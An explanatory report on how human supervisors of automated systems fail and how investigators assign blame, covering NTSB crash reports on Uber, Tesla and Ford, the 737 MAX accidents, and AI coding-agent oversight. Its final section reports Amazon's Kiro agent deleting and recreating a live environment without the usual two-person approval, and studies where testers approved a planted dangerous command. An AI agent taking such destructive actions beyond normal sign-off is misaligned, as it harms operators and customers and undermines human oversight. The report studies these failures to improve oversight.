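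The NTSB's six recommendations are a better guide than its cause statement to what it wanted to change. It addressed none of them to test operators.

| Recipient | What the NTSB asked for |
|---|---|
| NHTSA (two) | Require companies that test automated vehicles to submit safety self-assessments, and evaluate them, including how companies monitor operators |
| Arizona (two) | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit |
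| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (one) | Tell other states about the crash and urge them to adopt the same requirements |
| Uber (one) | Finish introducing its safety management system |

Uber received only one recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board because it had already made many changes. It had put a second person back in each car, cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. The software no longer delayed emergency braking or discarded an object's earlier positions, and it accounted for jaywalkers. Uber simulated the crash with its newer software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

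The NTSB named Vasquez as the probable cause, but none of its recommendations concerned Vasquez. It made two recommendations to NHTSA, which the cause statement did not mention. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. But when the NTSB published its report, 20 months after the crash, the state had not changed its rules, and any other company could still test vehicles there at 45 mph with one unmonitored operator.

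## Tesla and Ford driver-assistance crashes

Vasquez was an employee, and Uber could have checked her recordings. Most people who supervise a car that steers itself are private drivers, and only the manufacturer can monitor them, through sensors in the car. The NTSB investigated four crashes that happened between 2016 and 2019 in Teslas using Autopilot, and two that happened in 2024 in Fords using BlueCruise, a similar driver-assistance system. All six cars had Level 2 automation, which requires the driver to watch the road throughout. None of the six drivers braked or steered away before the impact.

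### Four Teslas

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. The car drove under the trailer without slowing, and its driver died. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy calls it the first fatal crash in the United States involving partial automation.

Autopilot's only measure of the driver's attention was the force of hands on the steering wheel. The NTSB reports that Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, about 1 percent of the time. The car displayed seven visual warnings, six of which escalated to a chime. Each time, the driver touched the wheel briefly and the warning stopped. A driver could therefore satisfy Autopilot with an average of one second of contact every minute and a half. Since the sensor could not show where he was looking, the 25 seconds are better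 evidence of how little contact the warnings required than of how much attention he paid.

In January 2018, a Tesla Model S hit the back of a fire engine parked on a motorway in Culver City, California. The vehicle ahead of the Tesla had just changed lanes, and Autopilot accelerated because it had no vehicle left to follow. Nobody was hurt. The car's sensor had detected the driver's hands on the steering wheel for 51 seconds in nearly 14 minutes.

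Two months later, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into a concrete barrier at about 70 mph. The driver, who died, had been playing a game on his phone. A metal cushion in front of the barrier should have softened the impact, but an earlier crash had flattened it and the state had not repaired it.

The fourth crash, in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, was much like the one in Williston. A lorry crossed the road, a Model 3 drove under its trailer, and the driver died. He had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before the crash, which is too short a time for vigilance to fade. If he was relying on Autopilot, he had either learned to do so on earlier drives or switched it on to do something else.

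### San Antonio

The Fords that crashed had a camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's eyes, so investigators could tell where the driver was looking without having to guess from the steering wheel. In San Antonio, a Ford Mustang Mach-E traveling at 75 mph hit a stationary Honda. In the five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the navigation screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each glance he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

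BlueCruise gave a distraction alert after a driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance back was normally enough to restart the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, look back for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, while watching the road only 4 percent of the time. The monitoring software classed the San Antonio driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash, with medium to high confidence.

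Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, tests whether cars detect this pattern. To meet its requirements, a car must detect when the driver's glances away from the road add up to ten seconds within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash.

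It is less certain that another alert would have saved the Honda's driver. The Ford had already given two, at 29 and 8 seconds before impact. When the second sounded, the Honda was nearly 900 feet ahead on a straight, lit road. The Ford's driver had time to stop, but he looked up only briefly before returning to the screen. He told police he had been following directions to a charging station and said, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

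BlueCruise was also very unlikely to stop for the Honda by itself. It controls speed with adaptive cruise control, which follows the vehicle ahead and slows when that vehicle does. Ford designed this cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and make the car brake hard unnecessarily. But Ford let drivers use BlueCruise hands-free at up to 80 mph.

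Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, remained as a backup, but it brakes only when the combined signal from the camera and radar reaches its highest confidence level. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond when a car approaches a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. In those conditions, the driver was therefore the only safeguard that Ford had reason to expect would work.

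The owner's manual does not mention that cruise control ignores stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. The NTSB nevertheless ruled out unfamiliarity with the system, partly because the driver had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. He knew he was supposed to watch the road, but ordinary driving probably would not have taught him about a limit that matters only when a vehicle has stopped in a motorway lane.

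### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra, and the drivers of both stopped cars died.

The Ford's driver had been drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, the liquid part of blood. To estimate her level at the time of the crash, the NTSB first converted this to a figure for whole blood, then added back what her body would have eliminated in the meantime:

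blood alcohol at crash = (serum alcohol ÷ 1.2) + (hours elapsed × elimination rate)

With elimination rates of 0.01 to 0.025 g/dL per hour, this gives a blood alcohol concentration of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08. A separate test found cannabis, but nobody recorded when the hospital or police took that sample.

The driver-monitoring system recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen for all of the last five seconds. But a still image from two seconds before impact shows her left hand holding a dark, straight-edged object at the top of the steering wheel. In November 2024, investigators had a man sit in the same position in a parked Mach-E and look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera sits below the top of the wheel, facing the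 driver, and has no view of what is between the driver's eyes and the road.

This test shows that she could have used a phone without triggering an alert, but not that she did. Her records list no call or text at the moment of the crash, and investigators never obtained the phone, so the NTSB called phone use only "likely".

Other drivers do learn to work around monitoring. Homendy described a 2024 study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Drivers in the study gradually learned the sequence of warnings and found gaps when they could do other things.

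Speed mattered more in Philadelphia than in San Antonio. The table compares the distance at which each driver could have seen the stopped car with the distance needed to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 0.7 g.

| Case | Clear view | Distance needed to stop | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio at 75 mph | 1,300 feet | 430 feet | 7.9 seconds |
| Philadelphia at 71 mph | 524 feet | 397 feet | 1.2 seconds |
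| Philadelphia at 45 mph, the speed limit | 524 feet | 196 feet | 5.0 seconds |

In the spare time, the driver has to notice the car ahead and realise that it is not moving. In Philadelphia this time may have been even shorter, because a third car ahead of the Ford swerved around the Elantra just in time. The NTSB could not establish when the third car swerved, since BlueCruise recorded only the two seconds before the crash. A sober, attentive driver at the Ford's actual speed would have found it difficult to react in time.

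The Ford's sensors identified the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero out of five. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds.

BlueCruise could have prevented some of the speeding. Ford sells a version of its cruise control that adjusts to speed limits, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it. They can also set this cruise control to run up to 20 mph over the limit, so even then the car could have entered the work zone at 65 mph.

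The NTSB attributed both drivers' inattention partly to overreliance on the automation. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to "complacency" applies here too. The San Antonio driver's repeated glances away from the road and ignored alerts are evidence of disengagement, but people also stare at navigation screens when driving manually, and the NTSB had no record of how he drove manually. The case for overreliance is weaker in the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB could not determine how familiar the driver was with BlueCruise, and someone driving drunk at 3 a.m. with a phone in her hand might have been just as inattentive in an ordinary car.

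### The updated software and Ford's response

Both cars' software was several years old when the NTSB met on 31 March 2026 to decide the causes of the crashes. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise.

In *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*, Noble quotes Ford's statement that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Ford called alcohol a key factor "in these incidents" and promised to consider the recommendations seriously. It also pointed out that, from version 1.4, drivers cannot use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking off.

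Ford's point about defects is accurate in a narrow sense. The NTSB found no broken parts, and the cruise control was not supposed to slow for the Honda, so the cars could crash into stationary vehicles while working as designed. Ford's remark about alcohol also needs qualifying. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, but police found no sign of intoxication in the San Antonio driver. The man in the Honda in San Antonio had a very high blood alcohol level, which may explain why he had stopped there.

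According to Noble, Ford also said that emergency braking and speed-limiting cruise control were not found to be factors in either crash. That is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's causal statements. The NTSB stated that the partial automation, including emergency braking, contributed to the San Antonio crash by failing to detect the Honda, and that Ford's poor integration of speed control contributed to the Philadelphia crash.

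The NTSB asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring so that it adds up short glances and can tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or the road. It also asked Ford to require emergency braking and sensible speed limits whenever BlueCruise is on. Both requests cover only new vehicles, so they would not affect Fords already on the road.

Automatic braking may be the most effective protection. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. At higher speeds, up to about 90 mph, they must at least brake automatically. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In one study of rear-end collisions, that reduction in impact speed cut the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to under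 1 percent.

### How the NTSB's wording changed

The table summarises the six causal statements.

| Crash | What the driver did | What the system did | Probable cause | Where design or regulation appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Did not react to a crossing lorry | Did not brake | Lorry driver's failure to give way; car driver's inattention from overreliance | Autopilot's design contributed to the overreliance |
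| Culver City, 2018 | Did not react to a parked fire engine | Accelerated towards it | Driver's inattention and misuse; Autopilot's design | In the probable cause |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Was probably distracted by a phone game | Steered out of the lane towards a barrier | Autopilot's steering; driver's distraction and overreliance | System limits in the probable cause; weak driver monitoring as a contributing factor |
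| Delray Beach, 2019 | Did not react to a crossing lorry | Did not brake | Lorry driver's failure to give way; car driver's inattention from overreliance | Contributing factors: Autopilot's design, Tesla's failure to limit where it works, and NHTSA's failure to check safeguards |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Looked mainly at the navigation screen | Did not detect the stopped car | Driver's failure to respond, due to distraction and overreliance | Contributing factor: the system's inability to detect the car |
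| Philadelphia, 2024 | Drove drunk, well over the limit, and probably used a phone | Identified the stopped car too late to brake | Driver's failure to respond, due to alcohol, distraction, overreliance and misuse | Contributing factor: Ford's poor integration of speed control |

Between 2017 and 2020, the NTSB's wording gave more weight to design. In its 2017 decision on Williston, it treated Autopilot's design only as a reason for the driver's overreliance. In its 2019 decision on Culver City, it made the design part of the probable cause. It began the Mountain View statement with what Autopilot did, before anything the driver failed to do. For Delray Beach, it put the two drivers first again but added the failures of Tesla and NHTSA.

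The 2026 statements partly returned to the earlier approach. Both give only the driver's failure and the reasons for it as the probable cause. Neither mentions NHTSA or the weaknesses in Ford's driver monitoring, although investigators had spent a day testing the monitoring and devoted a section of their report to its weaknesses.

Some of the variation comes from differences between the crashes. In Mountain View, Autopilot did something dangerous, while in Williston and Delray Beach it failed to respond to a danger that a lorry driver had created. Culver City and San Antonio are a fairer comparison because in both a distracted driver hit a stationary vehicle in a motorway lane and the car did nothing to prevent it. The NTSB included the system's design in the probable cause of the Culver City crash in 2019, but listed it among the contributing factors for San Antonio in 2026.

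Ford's system was better, which may justify the difference. Its camera measured gaze directly, and it allowed hands-free driving only on mapped motorways. The NTSB praised both features, which were similar to safeguards it had asked other manufacturers for after Williston. But it also concluded that Ford's monitoring "does not effectively mitigate" distraction, which is similar to its criticism of Tesla's. It did not explain why it included that weakness in its statement of cause for one crash but not the other.

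Of the 20 findings in the 2026 report, only two explain why the Ford drivers failed to respond. Four concern shortcomings in Ford's systems, and five concern federal rules that are missing or late. The NTSB addressed three of its six new recommendations to NHTSA, two to Ford and one to the Department of Transportation. NTSB member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership", according to Shepardson.

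The NTSB (2026) put overreliance on automation first in the headline of its press release but gave most of the text to gaps in standards and oversight. Someone who reads only the headline or the probable cause will learn mainly about two inattentive drivers.

### NHTSA and foreseeable misuse

Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can order a recall. It has to decide whether a type of vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, but it does not have to rank the causes of a particular crash. American courts have held since the 1970s that a defect can include failures caused by owners' ordinary misuse, if the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen that misuse. If thousands of drivers predictably become inattentive, the car's failure to allow for this can therefore be a defect.

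NHTSA did not reach that conclusion at first. It opened an investigation of Autopilot after the Williston crash and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. It reasoned that the system had worked as designed and that Autopilot required the driver's continual attention. The lorry should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, long enough for him to act.

In August 2021, NHTSA opened another investigation after Teslas using driver assistance repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at the roadside. The agency reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59, the hazard had been visible for five seconds or more. NHTSA concluded in April 2024 that Autopilot monitored drivers too weakly for a system that let them do so little, and that this mismatch led to "foreseeable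 misuse and avoidable crashes".

In 2017, NHTSA took the fact that the driver had time to react as a sign that the human had failed, but by 2024 it treated the same fact about dozens of drivers as evidence against the car. This change is reasonable, since one driver who misses an obvious lorry may simply be careless, but many drivers missing obvious hazards while using the same system suggest a problem with how drivers are expected to supervise it. To be sure, NHTSA would also need to know how often comparable drivers miss such hazards without Autopilot, which crash reports alone cannot show.

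Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to recall about 2 million vehicles in December 2023. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention, and suspended Autopilot's steering for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. When NHTSA closed the investigation four months later, it immediately opened a review of whether the remedy worked. Updated cars had continued to crash. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, so drivers who misused the system could avoid that part of the safeguard.

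Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, also steers through junctions and city streets but, despite its name, remains at Level 2. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating it in about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened an investigation of 2.88 million cars over traffic violations, such as running red lights or changing lanes into oncoming traffic. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) lists 58 reports at that stage, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

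It is hard for a supervising driver to tell that a car will fail to stop at a red light, because the car behaves normally until the moment it should brake. A car that approaches at 40 mph and normally brakes gently, at 0.3 g, would start braking 178 feet before the stopping point. Even hard braking at 0.7 g takes 76 feet, so the driver has 102 feet, or 1.7 seconds, to notice that the car is not slowing and press the pedal. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that leaves about 0.2 seconds to decide whether to intervene. Cautious drivers can brake earlier, but doing so at every red light would defeat the purpose of the automation.

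Noble reported in spring 2026 that the poor-visibility investigation was still under way. NHTSA has continued to receive reports of new crashes. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a crash on Route 55 in New Jersey that killed a school board member. Tesla had confirmed that driver assistance was "engaged" but redacted the details. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths, also from partly redacted filings. An "engaged" system may not have been on at impact, because NHTSA's reporting order covers any crash in which the system was in use during the previous 30 seconds. Without the redacted details, outsiders cannot tell whether the driver failed to intervene while the system was on or had just switched it off.

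Ford has similar trouble with NHTSA, which told Shepardson in March that it had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

### Tesla's case for the driver's responsibility

Tesla says it tells drivers to stay attentive and ready to take over, and that they remain responsible for the car. Xinhua notes that the company's website describes Full Self-Driving as working under a driver's supervision. At Level 2, the driver does have to watch the road, and many of the crashes that NHTSA reviewed would probably not have happened if drivers had done what Tesla asked.

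Manufacturers can give drivers the same duty but leave them with very different ideas about the car. The NTSB cites an IIHS survey of people who owned Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. The share who were comfortable treating the system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent by manufacturer. Owners who were more comfortable also reported doing more things other than driving. Different manufacturers may attract different buyers, so the survey cannot prove that design or marketing caused the gap. But it suggests that an instruction in the manual is a poor guide to what owners believe, and the manufacturer is in a much better position than any single driver to discover this.

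### The Benavides verdict

A federal jury in Miami weighed that argument in 2025. On the night of 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car, travelling at about 60 mph, went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

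McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control but left its steering on. Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible and that no car available in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee accepted some of the blame but testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in the way.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it was not designed for. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had already asked manufacturers of Level 2 cars to prevent drivers from using the systems outside their intended conditions. The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of withholding crash data that their own expert recovered from the car's computer.

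On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla's bill was therefore:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Tesla was assigned a third of the fault but owed nearly three-quarters of the $329 million total award. This resembles the split between blame and payment in the mock-juror research. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

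Percentages let the jury record that both the driver and Tesla were at fault and that the driver was more so, which a single incident code cannot do. But no measurement could show that Tesla's share was 33 percent rather than 25 or 40, and another jury might well have chosen a different figure.

Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence supported the jury's decision. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

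### An intervention in Katy, Texas

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using an automated driving assistance system. The NTSB stated in its preliminary report that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. If so, this was not a case of a supervisor failing to stop the car after the system made a mistake.

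Both accounts can be true, because a driver can override the system while it is on. But this driver acted, whereas the drivers in the six earlier NTSB cases failed to act. The crash is closer to what Awad and colleagues called a "bad intervention", in which the backup driver takes over and causes the harm. "Driver failed to intervene" would be the wrong code for it, and counting it only as a crash with driver assistance engaged would hide who was controlling the speed.

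An NTSB preliminary report gives early facts but no probable cause, and the most important question for prevention is why the driver pressed the accelerator. If he meant to brake, it was a slip, and a car that limits acceleration towards an obstacle might have reduced the harm. If he meant to speed up because the system was driving too slowly, he may have expected it to keep steering and braking safely, much as McGee had assumed in Key Largo. In that case, a clear warning that the accelerator overrides the brakes would be more useful than another reminder to watch the road.

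## Airline pilots and users of AI agents as supervisors

Most drivers get little or no training in supervising a car that steers itself. Airline pilots rehearse failures in simulators and fly in pairs with written checklists. People who use AI agents often work alone and are not required to have any training. In both aviation and the use of AI agents, companies have relied on the supervisor to catch a machine's faults, and people have then disagreed about whether the supervisor or the way supervision was set up had failed.

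### The 737 MAX and its automatic trim

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft of the same model crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, false readings from one sensor activated software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

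NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains what MCAS did. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still read too high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

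The pilots therefore had to supervise a machine while flying manually. Boeing's training course for pilots moving to the MAX did not mention MCAS, according to the Ethiopian final report, which AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces at length.

On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew countered each push with the trim switches, though not fully at the end. They had not diagnosed the fault. Two other switches, which cut power to the stabiliser's motor, would have stopped MCAS for good.

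A different crew had flown the same aircraft, with the same fault, on its previous flight. The captain noticed the automatic trimming after it had activated several times, and he cut power to it. When he restored the power, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it again and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. After landing, he told an engineer about speed, altitude and control-pressure warnings, and the next crew took off with the fault still present.

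The Ethiopian crew had guidance that Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued after the Lion Air crash. They cut power to the electric trim, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and the captain had to pull on the control column with about 80 to 110 pounds of force to stay level. The first officer could not turn the manual trim wheel. In later simulator tests, restoring the trim took about 40 turns of the wheel, and even one turn was extremely difficult. The data suggest that the crew turned the power back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

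### What Boeing assumed the pilots would do

Before certification, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed pilots would easily recognise the stabiliser movement, act immediately to relieve the control forces, and follow the existing runaway stabiliser procedure if the movement continued. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the expected response time as three seconds and reports that the Lion Air pilots took longer.

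The difference a few seconds makes can be worked out from the Ethiopian flight, where the first activation moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in about nine seconds:

movement after 3 seconds ≈ (4.6 − 2.1) × 3 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.8 units

A pilot who used the trim switch after three seconds would have limited the movement to about a third of the total. The Ethiopian captain was already pulling on the column, but he did not use the switch until about 12 seconds after the movement began, and then for only two seconds.

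Boeing had tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor fault that caused it. On the real flights, the sensor's false readings also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree.

Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", based on how it assumed pilots would respond. That classification determined how much protection the design needed. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* reports the Indonesian finding that, as a result, relying on one sensor met all certification requirements. The optimistic assumption about pilots therefore also removed a reason to add a second sensor, which could have prevented the unintended activation.

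### Crew action and design in the investigations

In October 2019, Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, published their final report on Lion Air Flight 610. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) disclaims any intention to imply blame and ends its analysis with nine contributing factors. The KNKT explained, as quoted by World of Aviation, that these are in chronological order, which does not indicate how much each contributed. Boeing's assumptions come first because they were the earliest. The report also criticises the crew, who communicated unclearly with each other and did not declare an emergency (GlobalSpec). Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, nevertheless called Boeing the "catalyst", a ranking that the KNKT's list was meant to avoid.

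The Ethiopian investigators ranked the causes in their December 2022 report, naming MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause and listing ten contributing factors. All ten concern the aircraft's design or Boeing's training and guidance, not the crew's actions.

The NTSB took part in the investigation because Boeing designed the aircraft in the United States. In a statement accompanying further comments, it objected to "insufficient attention to the human performance aspects of the accident" (NTSB, 2023). The objection had some basis, because the Ethiopian pilots left the engines at take-off thrust and the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The captain also tried to engage the autopilot while the stick shaker was active, contrary to procedure.

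The Ethiopian report does discuss these actions, and it attributes the high thrust to the faulty sensor, which stopped the automatic throttle from reducing power. The crew got no warning of this. Simulator crews who later tried to copy the captain's short use of the trim switch said their instinct was to hold it for longer. But they knew what was coming, so their reaction is weak evidence of what a surprised crew would do.

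| Investigator | Ranking of causes | Treatment of design | Treatment of the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNKT (Lion Air) | Nine unranked factors | Assumptions about pilots and reliance on one sensor | Criticises communication and failure to declare an emergency |
| Ethiopian investigators | MCAS first, then ten contributing factors | In the probable cause and throughout the factors | Discussed in the analysis, absent from the causes |
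| NTSB, 2019 | None | Boeing did not test the combined alerts | Compares responses with Boeing's assumptions, without judging the pilots |

The previous Lion Air flight shows that a crew could survive the fault, which is some support for including crew performance among the causes. But the NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another, and that none of them, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed.

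### Treating the pilot's response as a design claim

The NTSB made its 2019 recommendations before either foreign investigation had finished. It said its report "does not analyze the actions of the pilots involved", and addressed all seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, considering every alert that could accompany an unintended control movement, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as expected. It also asked the FAA to have other airliners reviewed in the same way and to tell foreign regulators. Finally, it asked the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and require manufacturers to use them, and to do the same for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

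A manufacturer that counts on a human response is making a claim about its design, and should have evidence for that claim as it would for the strength of a wing. An assumption such as "the pilot will respond within three seconds" can then be found wrong before anyone has crashed. Regulators may still ask whether a particular pilot should have done better, but they don't have to settle that before they act.

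Producing the evidence is difficult. A joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods had probably appeared since, but it did not name one that was ready to use. Rare failures also need large tests. If nobody fails in a test, a standard approximation gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence:

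highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

If 20 pilots all respond correctly, as many as 15 percent of pilots might still fail. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Pilots in a simulator also expect something to go wrong. But small tests can expose a badly wrong assumption, and a few sessions with all the alerts on might have exposed this one.

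### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending stopped working in part of mainland China for about 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that an engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, which tried to fix a problem by deleting and recreating the software environment it was working in. The account came from four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and Amazon never published its internal report.

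Normally two people have to approve such a change. But Gizmodo relays that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, whose access was unusually broad, and could make the change without approval. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents, says that Kiro "bypassed" the sign-off. That word could suggest that Kiro defeated a safeguard, but in the press accounts the safeguard did not apply to it.

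Amazon disputes that the outage was an AI failure. In a public statement, it attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It says the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer's broad permissions were "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", though Amazon says the newspaper's report of a second AWS incident is entirely false.

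Amazon's point about access is fair, because an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment by hand. But an engineer would not necessarily have done so, and Kiro reportedly chose deletion as the remedy.

"User error" is also an odd term for a misconfigured role. Permissions determine whether a second person must check a change, so setting them wrongly is a failure of the oversight arrangement, even if one employee made the mistake. The person who configured the role may not have been the engineer using Kiro. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, which changes the oversight arrangement. As with Uber after the Tempe crash, the explanation focused on one person, but the remedy was to add a second.

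The public accounts leave out whether Kiro displayed a request to delete the environment and the engineer accepted it. This matters for the engineer's responsibility, because accepting such a request would mean the engineer missed a chance to intervene, whereas there was no such chance if the permissions let Kiro proceed without approval.

### How often people approve what an agent asks to do

Coding agents commonly ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of such requests. When the agent presents a whole plan, they reject it 39 percent of the time.

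A high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them. To measure how well people review, an experimenter has to know which requests are dangerous.

A research vendor ran an experiment for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

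The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, who may do better. The decline during sessions resembles the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic published the results to promote an automated reviewer as a replacement for manual approval, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. Still, given the 13.6 percent result, these biases would have to be very large for manual approval to be a dependable safeguard.

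People describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, and 77 percent said they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that checking defeats the purpose of a faster tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

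Reviewing an agent's code carefully does not seem to make people careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. An action can do harm that never appears in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password.

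In Wu and colleagues' study, 70 percent of developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not heard of one. The gap remained after controlling for how often and how long developers had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably does not make developers careless, but the result gives little reason to expect warnings to help. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own habits.

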